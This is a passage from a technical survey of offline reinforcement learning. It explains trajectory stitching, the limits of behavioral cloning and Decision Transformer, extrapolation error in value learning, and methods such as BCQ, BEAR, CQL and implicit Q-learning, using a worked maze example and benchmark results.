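A user who knew the map could first request E and then D. Kumar and colleagues argue that goal conditioning in general works well when the chosen input fits the task, but that choosing it requires some knowledge of how the task breaks into parts. Dynamic programming methods find the intermediate stops from the data.

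Ghugare and colleagues make the gap precise with an example that has five states and two policies, which contribute equal amounts of data. One policy goes from state 1 through state 3 to state 4, and the other goes from state 2 through state 3 to state 5. States 4 and 5 are terminal. No trajectory contains both 2 and 4, so this pair has probability zero in training, however many trajectories the policies produce.

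A clone of the combined log behaves differently. At state 3 it goes to 4 or 5 with equal probability, so half of its journeys from 2 end at 4. In the discounted frequencies used above, the pair has probability

$$p^\beta(2)\,p^\beta(4\mid 2)=\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\times\frac{\gamma^2}{2}=\frac{(1-\gamma)\gamma^2}{4}$$

which is above zero for any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The clone visits each single state as often as the log does, yet it visits different pairs of states.

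Ghugare and colleagues define combinatorial generalization as the difference in performance between these two sets of pairs. Let $f^\pi(s,g)$ measure how well a policy $\pi$ gets from $s$ to a goal $g$, for instance by its success rate. The quantity is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\substack{s\sim p^\beta(s)\\ g\sim p^\beta(g\mid s)}}\big[f^\pi(s,g)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\substack{h\sim p(h),\;s\sim p^{\beta_h}(s)\\ g\sim p^{\beta_h}(g\mid s)}}\big[f^\pi(s,g)\big]$$

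In the first term, starts and goals come from the clone, which can switch policies at every state. In the second, they come from a single policy chosen for the whole trajectory, as in training. A value near zero means the policy handles new combinations as well as familiar ones, and a large negative value means it handles new ones much worse.

More data may not help. The usual guarantees of supervised learning assume that test and training examples come from the same distribution. Under the definition above, the two distributions differ however much data there is, so success on a pair that never occurs in training depends on how the network happens to generalize. Dynamic programming avoids this problem because it learns from single transitions, and the log contains every transition on the way from 2 to 4.

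### Testing cloning on pairs it has not seen

Ghugare and colleagues attribute the overlap between training trajectories and the start-goal pairs used in testing in the *D4RL* mazes to how the data was collected. The recorded trajectories began in one region and ended in a few goal regions, and the tests drew their starts and goals from similar regions.

They therefore made new datasets in the same mazes. Each data-collecting policy stayed in its own part of the maze, with only a small overlap between parts, and the tests required travel from one part to another. They also randomized starts and goals so that the direction of travel would no longer depend mainly on the current location.

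Both Decision Transformer and the simpler network from *RvS* performed poorly on these tasks. Decision Transformer improved little with ten times more data (10 million transitions) or with extra layers.

To fix this, they extend training examples through clusters of similar states, as described earlier, without changing the cloning algorithm. In half of the examples, a state from later in a second trajectory replaces the original goal. In the maze, one example is "from A, with goal E, go to E." Journeys from C also pass through E and continue to D, so the procedure can produce the example "from A, with goal D, go to E," which the log lacked. A clone trained on it can go from A to E to D and earn 7.

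Ghugare and colleagues prove that replacing the goal once approximates a policy that switches trajectories once, provided that nearby states are about equally easy to reach. This condition can fail when a wall separates nearby states.

Across ten environments, the change improved the supervised methods' generalization by up to a factor of 2.5. It raised the success rate of *RvS* on five of six maze tasks and on all four tasks with only images as input. Decision Transformer improved on three of those four.

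One of the image tasks used returns instead of goals. Two policies had each collected one of two keys, for a reward of 1, and the test requested a return of 2. The researchers measured distance by comparing pixels directly and were surprised by how well this worked. Results improved further when they clustered maze states by position alone, using knowledge that a learner wouldn't normally have.

Despite these gains, cloning still does not rank routes by reward. If two routes lead from A to D, the new examples include both, and the clone copies each in proportion to how often it occurs.

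### When does an unseen request work anyway?

Behavioral cloning sometimes succeeded on the new tasks, and Ghugare and colleagues investigated why. In a tiny environment they built, three of ten training runs of Decision Transformer succeeded on an unseen pair of start state and goal. Those three models had learned to go up from the start state whatever the goal, while the other seven had learned to go right for that goal whatever the state. Both rules fit the training data perfectly. When the researchers changed the data so that the correct move from the start depended on the goal, all ten runs failed.

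In a second environment, all ten runs succeeded by ignoring the goal, and all ten failed once the researchers removed that shortcut. Success on an unseen pair may therefore be due to a coincidence in the logged data.

Zang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sub-Optimal Trajectory Stitching*, reached a more favorable conclusion about goal conditioning after comparing methods on a simulated point moving around a wall. In their easy dataset, every trajectory from the start moved toward a crossroads, and others passed through it to the goal. The return-conditioned clone did well there because it had only one way to leave the start. The hard dataset added trajectories that led elsewhere from the start. The return-conditioned clone then did worse than a clone trained on only the best tenth of the data, while the goal-conditioned clone did better.

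The maze in the hundred-trajectory example is a hard case because it includes exit F. Without F, every clone would go from A to E, and a clone asked for a return of 7 would continue to D.

Zang and colleagues conclude that goal-conditioned cloning can stitch to the extent that it generalizes to unknown goals. Their upper bound on its shortfall against an expert is a sum of several terms, one of which shrinks as the dataset grows. Another sums the differences in how often each state-goal pair occurs in testing and in the log, and it does not shrink when the same policies supply more data. The bound is consistent with Ghugare and colleagues' view that a larger dataset alone is not enough, though a network may still handle a pair it never saw.

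How well behavioral cloning joins fragments may depend on how the network represents states. In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the failure to representations that don't reflect which states follow one another. If successive states had similar representations, an unseen pair of state and goal would look more like a familiar one. They added a training objective that encourages this similarity and report competitive results on difficult tasks with unseen pairs.

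*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) reports that plain goal-conditioned cloning has moderate success in the smaller mazes of OGBench, a newer benchmark for reaching goals, but does poorly as the journeys get longer. The proposed remedy again supplies new goals during training, this time from a generative model, and it improves results on a variety of stitching tasks. Many of the recorded trajectories in OGBench idled after reaching their goal, so the researchers recollected the datasets.

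### Adding learned values to the copy

Other repairs keep the sequence model but change the number it receives. In the maze, running the Bellman backup to convergence gives the move from A to E a value of 7. If this value replaces the recorded return of 3, the training data pairs E with 7 and F with 4, so a request for 7 sends the traveler to E. Kumar and colleagues note that cloning with a learned value as its extra input can work quite well. Because the value learner joins the fragments, any error in its estimates passes into the copied policy.

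In *QHyer*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) list five versions of Decision Transformer from 2023 to 2025 that use learned values in some way. They object that all five keep the return-to-go as an input.

In goal-reaching tasks with a single reward at the end, the return-to-go is nearly useless. It is 1 throughout a successful trajectory and 0 throughout a failed one, so the same state gets opposite labels depending on which trajectory it came from. In data from a medium-sized AntMaze, Lei and colleagues found that the return-to-go gave a useful signal for only 25 percent of state-action pairs.

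QHyer replaces it with an estimate of how likely the program is to reach the goal after taking an action in a state. The estimate comes from a normalizing flow, a neural network that can compute exact probabilities. It distinguishes 92 percent of the pairs in the same data. A second network predicts a value near the highest that the log supports in the current state. This network is trained with expectile regression, which penalizes guesses that are too low more than guesses that are too high. The model then chooses an action to match that value.

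On the two medium AntMaze datasets, QHyer scored 92.2 and 94.0, where 100 is roughly expert performance, while Decision Transformer scored 0.8 and 0.5. On the two large mazes, QHyer scored 44.2 and 57.5, and Decision Transformer scored zero on both. Elastic Decision Transformer scored zero on all four datasets, so adjusting the history was not enough there.

Part of QHyer's advantage comes from its different network design, although removing only the learned values lowered its scores considerably. Ghugare and colleagues also found that, in tasks including AntMaze, most test pairs already occur in the data. The scores show that learned values help a sequence model in these mazes, but they are weaker evidence that the model links states that never occur together.

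QHyer learns its estimates by Monte Carlo, using goals from later in the same trajectory. In the maze, no traveler from A ever reached D, so a flow that fitted the log exactly would give D a probability of zero after the move from A to E. Any join there would again depend on how the network generalizes. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) examines what stitching requires when a program also collects its own data.

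## How do offline algorithms avoid trusting actions nobody took?

In the hundred-trajectory example, the Bellman backup compares only moves that appear in the log. But a neural network will produce a value for any move, including one that nobody made. Suppose E has a third exit, X, a dead end that gives no reward. No traveler in the log took it, so the training data doesn't determine its estimated value. If the network happens to estimate X at 8, a backup that takes the maximum over all three exits assigns 8 to E and 10 to the move from A to E. The learned policy then sends travelers from A through E to X, where they finish with 2. They would have finished with 4 at F or 7 by way of D.

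*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) called this problem extrapolation error. It can occur even if the network's estimates aren't too high on average. Suppose a state has ten untried actions, all worth 0, and the errors in their estimates are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates is about 1.54 on average, and taking the maximum always selects that one.

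A program that learns by trial and error can correct such mistakes: it goes to X, earns nothing and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that the optimism can even help such a program by leading it to explore unfamiliar actions. An offline learner never goes to X, so its estimate stays at 8.

### How the error spreads

The error at X also distorts the value of every move that leads toward it. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, bound the total error after $k$ backups:

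$$\zeta_k(s,a)\;\le\;\delta_k(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $\zeta_k$ is the distance between the estimate and the true optimal value, and $\delta_k$ is the error that the latest backup adds. If every backup adds 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the total error can grow to $0.1/(1-0.99)=10$. Training reduces $\delta_k$ only for state-action pairs in the log, so it can stay large for other pairs.

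Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the damage on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two programs used the same learning algorithm and received the same data, but only one controlled the robot. The passive program did much worse in every trial. The researchers conclude that the difference between the programs' initial policies was enough to cause the gap, since only the active program could test its own mistaken estimates.

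Training on a log of expert behavior did not help either. Because the log contained no mistakes, the program had no evidence that other actions were worse. It soon moved to non-expert actions, and its value estimates diverged. Kumar and colleagues saw the same failure with expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and adding more of that data did not fix it. Ordinary methods often did well, however, on logs of random behavior, in which every action has a fair chance of appearing.

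Between 2018 and 2021, researchers developed three ways to avoid trusting actions missing from the data. They constrained the policy to stay close to the logged actions, lowered the estimated values of untried actions, or designed the learning rule so that it never evaluates untried actions.

### Keeping the policy near the log

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ). It trains a generative model $G_\omega$ to imitate the actions that the log shows in each state. To act, the program draws $n$ candidate actions from this model, a second network adjusts each of them by at most $\Phi$, and the program takes the one with the highest estimated value:

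$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a_i+\xi_i}\;Q(s,a_i+\xi_i),\qquad a_i\sim G_\omega(s),\quad |\xi_i|\le\Phi,\quad i=1,\dots,n$$

With one candidate and no adjustment, BCQ amounts to behavioral cloning. With unlimited candidates and large adjustments, it approaches ordinary Q-learning and is just as exposed to untried actions. In the maze, a perfect generator proposes B nine times for every two times it proposes D, and never proposes X. The program therefore goes to D 18 percent of the time with one candidate, 63 percent with five and 87 percent with ten.

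For deterministic environments, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a version of their method that stores values in a table converges to the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. Such a policy at least matches the behavior policy from any state in the log. The guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, and early results with them were mixed. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that existing methods failed to outperform the behavior policy when a single policy had produced the data.

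The simplest constraint adds behavioral cloning to an existing algorithm. TD3 is a method for continuous actions that trains one network to estimate values and another to choose the action with the highest value. TD3+BC, which *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced, adds one term to the second network's objective. In the form given by *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), with the scaling of the values written out, it is

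$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{Q(s,\pi(s))}{\text{mean}\,|Q|}-\alpha\,\big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2\right]$$

Dividing by the average size of $Q$ gives $\alpha$ a similar effect in tasks with large and small rewards. Here, a larger $\alpha$ means more caution.

Suppose a state has one recorded action $a$, and the scaled value rises with slope $g$ as the action increases. The best compromise is then $a+g/(2\alpha)$. The policy moves from the recorded action toward higher estimated value, and a large $\alpha$ keeps the step short. This single change matched the best offline methods of the time with less than half the computation.

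The squared penalty works poorly when the log contains several good actions for the same situation. If half the recorded drivers steer left around an obstacle (−1) and half steer right (+1), the average penalty is smallest at 0. No driver took that action, and it hits the obstacle.

### Staying near the frequencies or within the support

A constraint that keeps the policy within the log's actions can also greatly reduce its return. Kumar and colleagues argue that BCQ in effect pulls the policy toward the log's action frequencies. If the logged behavior was nearly random, a policy that must resemble it will be nearly random too, even when the data clearly shows which actions are good.

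The maze shows how much this can cost. A common way to enforce closeness is to subtract a penalty for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$\max_\pi\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta\big)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

Each action's weight is its frequency in the log multiplied by a factor that grows with the action's value. At E, D has frequency 2/11 and value 5, and B has frequency 9/11 and value 1.

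| Constraint at E | Share of travelers sent to D | Average return of A → E and onward |
|---|---|---|
| Support only | 100% | 7.00 |
| KL penalty, $\alpha=1$ | 92% | 6.70 |
| KL penalty, $\alpha=2$ | 62% | 5.49 |
| KL penalty, $\alpha=4$ | 38% | 4.51 |
| Exact frequencies (cloning) | 18% | 3.73 |

All five policies avoid X. The KL penalty therefore gives no extra protection against untried actions here, and when $\alpha$ is above about 9.9, the route through E becomes worse than F. The support constraint requires only that an action be in the log, so the policy can take D every time.

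Frequencies are still somewhat useful, because a rare action has fewer recorded outcomes and so a less reliable estimated value. A support constraint handles this with a threshold. Kumar and colleagues forbid any action whose probability under the behavior policy is below $\varepsilon$. In the maze, setting $\varepsilon=0.1$ allows D, but raising it to $0.2$ forbids D and prevents the join.

Their theory describes the choice as a trade-off. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the learner may use. The long-run shortfall against the best possible policy is at most

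$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[C(\Pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta(s,a)]\Big]+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,L(\Pi)\right]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the log, $\delta$ bounds the error that each backup adds, $C(\Pi)$ measures how far the permitted policies can stray from the states in the log, and $L(\Pi)$ is the loss from excluding better policies. If the learner in the maze may go anywhere, $C(\Pi)$ is infinite, because the log never visits X. If it may only copy the log, $C(\Pi)$ is small but $L(\Pi)$ is large. Permitting every recorded move keeps $C(\Pi)$ finite and brings $L(\Pi)$ to zero.

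Turning this into an algorithm for continuous actions is difficult, because the learner doesn't know the behavior policy's probabilities. BEAR, the method that Kumar and colleagues built, compares a few recorded actions $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with a few of the policy's own actions $y_1,\dots,y_m$:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\operatorname{avg}\,k(x,x')+\operatorname{avg}\,k(y,y')-2\operatorname{avg}\,k(x,y)$$

The function $k$ scores how similar two actions are, and each average runs over all pairs of the kind shown: two recorded actions, two of the policy's actions, or one of each. This quantity, the maximum mean discrepancy, is low when actions from different groups are about as similar as actions from the same group. Among policies whose average discrepancy stays below 0.05, BEAR picks the one with the highest estimated value.

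With many samples, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it would also constrain frequencies. Kumar and colleagues found in simulations that with few samples it behaves roughly like a constraint on support. Four samples worked slightly better than ten. When they replaced the discrepancy with a KL constraint, the algorithm did worse on data from a half-trained policy, even after careful tuning. This supports their argument, though they concede that finding a sound way to match support in large continuous action spaces is still an open problem.

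### Lowering the values of untried actions

Instead of constraining the policy, a learner can make untried actions look unattractive. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), aims for value estimates that are lower bounds on the true values. It adds a penalty to the usual bootstrapping loss, which *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025), a study of training teams of programs offline, writes in the form

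$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}}+\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

The first expectation is over actions drawn from a chosen distribution $\mu$, such as the uniform distribution, and minimizing the loss pushes their values down. The second is over the actions in the log, and minimizing the loss pushes their values up.

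For a table of values the effect is easy to compute. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}}$ is half the squared error and $y(s,a)$ is the value that a normal backup would give, the loss is smallest at

$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

for every recorded action. Let $\mu$ give B, D and X a third each. The value of B becomes $1+0.59\alpha$ and that of D becomes $5-0.83\alpha$. X has no recorded outcome to hold its value in place, so training pushes it ever lower. With $\alpha=1$, E is worth 4.17, the move from A to E is worth 6.17, and the learner finds the joined path.

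The penalty applies to rare actions as well as untried ones. With $\alpha=3$, the estimate for D drops to 2.5 and the estimate for B rises to 2.78. The learner goes from A to E, expecting 4.78, then continues to B and earns 3, which is less than it would have earned at F. Too large a penalty has removed the join and made a common, mediocre move look better than it is.

### Learning only from recorded actions

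Both kinds of protection still ask the value network about actions that may not be in the log. Implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov and colleagues published in 2021, never does. It approximates the maximum with a statistic that it can compute from recorded actions alone, using two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_V=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big|\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2\Big],\quad u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

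$$\mathcal{L}_Q=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. A recorded action's squared error therefore has weight $\tau$ when the action is worth more than $V(s)$ and $1-\tau$ when it is worth less. With $\tau=0.5$ the two weights are equal and $V(s)$ is the ordinary average. A higher $\tau$ pulls $V(s)$, which is called the $\tau$-expectile, up toward the value of the best recorded action.

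At E, the recorded moves are worth 1 with probability 9/11 and 5 with probability 2/11. The expectile is the value $m$ at which the weighted pulls from above and below balance:

$$\tau\cdot\tfrac{2}{11}\,(5-m)=(1-\tau)\cdot\tfrac{9}{11}\,(m-1)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m=\frac{9+\tau}{9-7\tau}$$

| $\tau$ | Value of E | Value of A → E | Better move at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 3.73 | F |
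| 0.6 | 2.00 | 4.00 | equal |
| 0.7 | 2.37 | 4.37 | E |
| 0.9 | 3.67 | 5.67 | E |
| 0.99 | 4.83 | 6.83 | E |

At $\tau = 0.5$, the values match those from the first round of policy improvement worked out earlier, and the learner picks F. It switches to the joined path once $\tau$ exceeds 0.6. The calculation never uses the untried exit X, so the network's estimate for X has no effect.

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as $\tau$ approaches 1, $V(s)$ approaches the value of the best action in the support. But a very high $\tau$ makes training harder because a few data points dominate the loss. The team used $\tau = 0.9$ for AntMaze, where they found a high setting crucial, and 0.7 for simulated walking and running.

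The values don't yet say how to act. Implicit Q-learning obtains its policy by a weighted form of cloning, in which a recorded action counts for more if its value exceeds the state's:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\alpha}\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big]$$

With enough data and a flexible policy, the solution is $\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$ up to a constant, the same policy that the KL penalty gives. The method learns values from any action within the data's support, but the policy it acts with also depends on how often the data contains each action. With the AntMaze settings ($\tau=0.9$, $\alpha=0.1$), almost every traveler from A would go to E and then D. With the walking settings ($\tau=0.7$, $\alpha=1/3$), a quarter of them would still go to F.

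### What has replaced the founding methods

All of these algorithms have direct descendants. TD3+BC had become a standard baseline by 2023, when *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* extended it with design choices from later work to create ReBRAC. Other newer descendants replace the policy network, because a network that outputs a single action cannot represent data in which some drivers steer left and others steer right.

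Flow Q-learning (2025) first trains a "teacher" on the log. The teacher is a flow-matching model, a generative model that turns random noise into an action through a series of small steps. A "student" network then learns to do this in one step while also seeking a high value:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s,x_0}\Big[-Q\big(s,\pi(s,x_0)\big)+\alpha\,\big\|\pi_{\text{teacher}}(s,x_0)-\pi(s,x_0)\big\|^2\Big]$$

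The penalty has the same form as in TD3+BC, but it compares the two networks' outputs separately for each noise vector $x_0$. Some noise vectors can lead to steering left and others to steering right, so the penalty no longer favors the crash in the middle.

In *GoldenStart*, Zhang, Sun and Xiong (2026) build on this method by choosing better noise. They try several noise vectors, keep the one whose action has the highest estimated value, and train another model to produce similar noise. This resembles BCQ's choice among candidates, but it happens earlier in the process. In a test with six crescent-shaped regions of reward, they removed the two best regions from the log. The offline policy concentrated on the best remaining regions, and the program found the removed ones only when it could act and learn by trial and error.

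Conservative methods have become less pessimistic. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) combines CQL's conservatism with backups of several lengths. Each backup follows the recorded trajectory for some number of steps before taking a maximum, and a parameter $\lambda$ sets how much weight the longer backups get. This keeps the estimates closer to the behavior policy's values, so a smaller penalty is enough.

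The maze suggests that this might prevent stitching. Ignoring the penalty, the shortest backup gives A → E a value of 7, and all longer ones follow the recorded travelers to B and give 3, so the mixture is $7-4\lambda$. The method still finds the join only if $\lambda$ is below 0.75. Kim and Oh report consistent improvements over methods with single-step backups on the *D4RL* tasks and prove that their method does at least as well as the behavior policy.

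In-sample learning, the approach behind implicit Q-learning, lives on in many methods for reaching goals. The 2026 method from Zheng and colleagues applies a related idea to whole stretches of a trajectory. A network learns the return $G(s,s_k,k)$ collected on the way from $s$ to a state $s_k$ exactly $k$ steps later, and the value of $s$ becomes

$$V(s)\;\leftarrow\;\max_{k,\,s_k}\;\Big[G(s,s_k,k)+\gamma^k V(s_k)\Big]$$

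The maximum covers only states the policy can reach from $s$ in $k$ steps. To act, the program imitates recorded behavior that leads toward the chosen state, draws several candidate actions and keeps the best.

Zheng and colleagues report that this matches or outperforms methods with fixed backup lengths on 50 OGBench tasks. All the comparisons for these newer methods come from the researchers who developed them.

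### Mistaking luck for skill

Even a logged action can have a misleading value, because it may have worked by chance. Suppose a traveler can take a tunnel that gives a reward of 9 one time in three and nothing otherwise, or a path that always gives 4. The tunnel gives 3 on average, so the path is better.

Kostrikov and colleagues met this problem when they designed their losses. The simplest design would apply the expectile directly to each recorded outcome of a move, its reward plus the value of what came next. With $\tau=0.9$, the tunnel would then be worth

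$$\frac{0.9\times\tfrac13\times 9}{0.9\times\tfrac13+0.1\times\tfrac23}\approx 7.4$$

and the learner would choose it over the path. The expectile favors high outcomes, and it can't tell whether a high outcome came from a good choice or a lucky one. Implicit Q-learning therefore has two losses. $\mathcal{L}_Q$ takes a plain average over the chance outcomes of each action, which gives the tunnel its correct value of 3, and $\mathcal{L}_V$ applies the expectile only across actions.

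The separation works only if the log contains enough outcomes to average. Fujimoto and colleagues show that a single recorded transition is enough to evaluate a move in a deterministic environment, but an exact value in a random environment may require infinitely many. If only three travelers took the tunnel, there is a 26 percent chance that at least two were lucky. The estimate would then be 6 or 9, and every method described above would accept the tunnel because it is a recorded action.

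Some later methods give up the separation altogether. In goal-reaching tasks, a common loss learns only a state value $V(s,g)$ for each goal $g$, and applies the expectile to the recorded next states:

$$\mathcal{L}_V=\mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big|\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2\Big],\quad u=r(s,g)+\gamma V(s',g)-V(s,g)$$

This formula doesn't include actions, so it counts a lucky arrival as though the traveler had chosen it. Taken literally, the backup from Zheng and colleagues has the same weakness in a random environment, because it takes the maximum over reachable states, which include the lucky end of the tunnel.

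Joining fragments makes the problem worse. Suppose a journey needs three such tunnels in a row, so that it succeeds once in 27 attempts. In the log, a different group of thirty travelers tried each tunnel, and about ten from each group got through. A learner can join a lucky crossing of each tunnel into a route that looks reliable. If the log held complete journeys instead, about 26 in 27 would end in failure and the danger would be obvious. Decision Transformer and other return-conditioned methods also confuse luck with skill, but they do so one recorded trajectory at a time.

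### Path mirages

*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure a path mirage. The learner commits to a route because some recorded trajectories succeeded on it, although the same route often leads elsewhere. The log doesn't record which goal the agent was pursuing or whether it meant to end up where it did, so the learner gets no direct warning.

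Bae and colleagues mainly tested their method on OGBench mazes with teleporters. Each entrance sends the robot to one of three exits at random, and an exit can lie in a dead zone where the robot cannot reach the goal. When they planned routes with ordinary learned distances, the planner chose the teleporters because they looked like shortcuts, and the robot succeeded about a third of the time.

Their remedy, Branch-aware Graph Planning, first looks for places where the future is hard to predict. A transformer learns to predict the next few actions and states, and each recorded state gets a score

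$$\mathcal{U}^{(n)}(s_t)=\sum_{l=0}^{n-1}\gamma^l\,H\big(p(y_{t+l}\mid s_t,\,y_{t:t+l-1})\big)$$

where $y$ stands for an action together with the state it leads to, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The researchers look five steps ahead. They group the highest-scoring states into clusters and use a state from each cluster as a landmark on a map. Every recorded state then belongs to its nearest landmark.

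The map needs a cost for traveling from landmark $v_i$ to landmark $v_j$ on the way to goal $g$. Most planners use the estimated distance between the two. Bae and colleagues ask instead where travelers ended up after $v_j$:

$$e_g(v_i,v_j)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(d(s_k,g)-d(s_i,g)\big)_+\Big]$$

Here $s_i$ is a state near $v_i$, $s_k$ is a state in any of the regions that recorded trajectories reached after $v_j$, and $d$ is the estimated distance to the goal. The plus sign means negative differences count as zero, so only setbacks add to the cost. Suppose a robot is 10 steps from its goal and a teleporter has exits 2, 6 and 25 steps from the goal. The setbacks are 0, 0 and 15, and the cost is their average, 5. If the third exit were a dead end, its distance would be infinite and the planner would remove the connection.

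Each distance is the sum of short hops between neighboring landmarks along the shortest path, because a single learned value for a distant goal is unreliable. The value network also trains only on short segments of trajectories, which limits how far an error from one random event can spread.

The gains are largest in the mazes with teleporters. Success rates there, in percent, were:

| Maze with teleporters | HIQL, the baseline it builds on | Best earlier method tested | Branch-aware planning |
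|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, direct journeys | 42 | 53 | 90 |
| Four-legged robot, short fragments | 36 | 39 | 92 |
| Four-legged robot, noisy exploration | 34 | 53 | 93 |
| Moving point, direct journeys | 18 | 45 | 99 |
| Moving point, short fragments | 34 | 44 | 98 |

In a large maze without teleporters, an earlier planner that joins fragments on a graph did slightly better than the newer method with the four-legged robot, scoring 96 percent to 93 on short fragments. The two tied at 88 percent on the hardest maze without teleporters, so the newer method's advantage with this robot comes mostly from handling traps. Its advantage with the moving point was broader, and on the short fragments of the giant maze it scored 99 percent to the planner's 81.

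Tests that removed parts of the method support the same conclusion. The full method succeeded 91.2 percent of the time on average across two of the robot's teleporter tasks. Success fell to 44.3 percent with ordinary connection costs and to 69.4 percent with randomly chosen landmarks. Training on whole trajectories lowered it by about 7 points.

Bae and colleagues also varied the number of active teleporters from none to four. When trained on logs of direct journeys, HIQL did well without teleporters but much worse as their number grew. When trained on logs of short fragments, it failed even without teleporters, and adding them raised its success rate to about 33 percent because they sometimes carried the robot to the goal by chance. With four teleporters, branch-aware planning still succeeded about 90 percent of the time.

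The reported scores use the best settings from a search over the method's main parameters, and results in the teleporter maze were sensitive to how many uncertain states became landmarks. The infinite cost also makes the planner avoid a dead end that occurs once in a thousand tries as strictly as one that occurs once in three. A more basic limit is that the planner counts only branches that appear in the recorded trajectories. If the log contained only successful journeys, the dead end would be missing from the map and the teleporter would look safe.

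## Can fragments be joined without bootstrapped values?

The dependable ways of joining fragments described so far use bootstrapped values, except for the extended training examples that Ghugare and colleagues built for cloning. Bootstrapped values cause problems with untried actions and lucky outcomes, so researchers have explored two alternatives. Some argue that a large enough neural network joins fragments without a special learning rule. Others write the joined trajectories out as new data, so that even plain cloning can learn from them.

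### Moving boxes on a grid

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues compared learning rules and network sizes in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025). Because trajectories in large problems such as AntMaze rarely share an exact state, they separate two situations:

- **Exact stitching:** some trajectories lead from the start to a waypoint and others lead from the same waypoint to the goal, but none covers the whole journey. The hundred-trajectory example is a case of this, with E as the waypoint.
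- **Generalized stitching:** no waypoint is shared. This would happen in the maze if the travelers from A and the travelers from C passed through different spots near E.

They also call a test *closed* if the agent can solve it without leaving the states in its training data, and *open* if an efficient solution is likely to pass through other states. An agent may fail an open test only because it reached unfamiliar states.

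In their environment, an agent carries boxes to target positions on a square grid. It can move in four directions, pick up a box or put one down. There are no walls and it can always pick a box up again, so it never gets stuck. Because the states are discrete, the researchers can tell exactly whether the agent has visited a state before.

The researchers tested DQN and C-learning, training the critic, the network that estimates the value of an action, either by Monte Carlo or by bootstrapping. DQN is a deep-learning form of Q-learning, and here it received a reward of 1 when every box was in place. C-learning trains a classifier to recognize states that are likely to come later. The researchers also tested contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), a Monte Carlo method that learns to distinguish the states that followed an action from randomly chosen ones. Each agent collected 500 million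 transitions, and the researchers repeated every run with five random seeds.

### When the waypoint is shared

The Quarters task tests exact stitching. In training, all the boxes start in one quarter of a six-by-six grid and the agent must carry them to an adjacent quarter. In the test, the agent must carry them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it can do by making two trips like those in training, one after the other.

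With one box, bootstrapped DQN was nearly perfect in both training and testing. The Monte Carlo methods, CRL and C-learning, did much worse in testing than in training. We would expect this from the maze, where no recorded journey from A ended at D. But DQN's test score also fell as the number of boxes grew, reaching 0 percent with four boxes.

DQN's failure has a different cause, because the test with several boxes is open. Suppose the agent carries one box straight to the far quarter while the other three wait at the start. Each step is familiar, but the boxes now lie in diagonally opposite quarters, an arrangement that training is unlikely to have produced. The agent could avoid such arrangements by first gathering all four boxes in an adjacent quarter, but that takes eight carries instead of four. Bortkiewicz and colleagues examined the failed runs and found more failures of this type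 as the number of boxes increased.

### When no waypoint is shared

The Few-to-Many task tests generalized stitching on a five-by-five grid. Some boxes start on their targets in training, but none do in testing. Because the targets are part of the goal, not the state, the agent can solve the test without leaving familiar states, so the test is closed.

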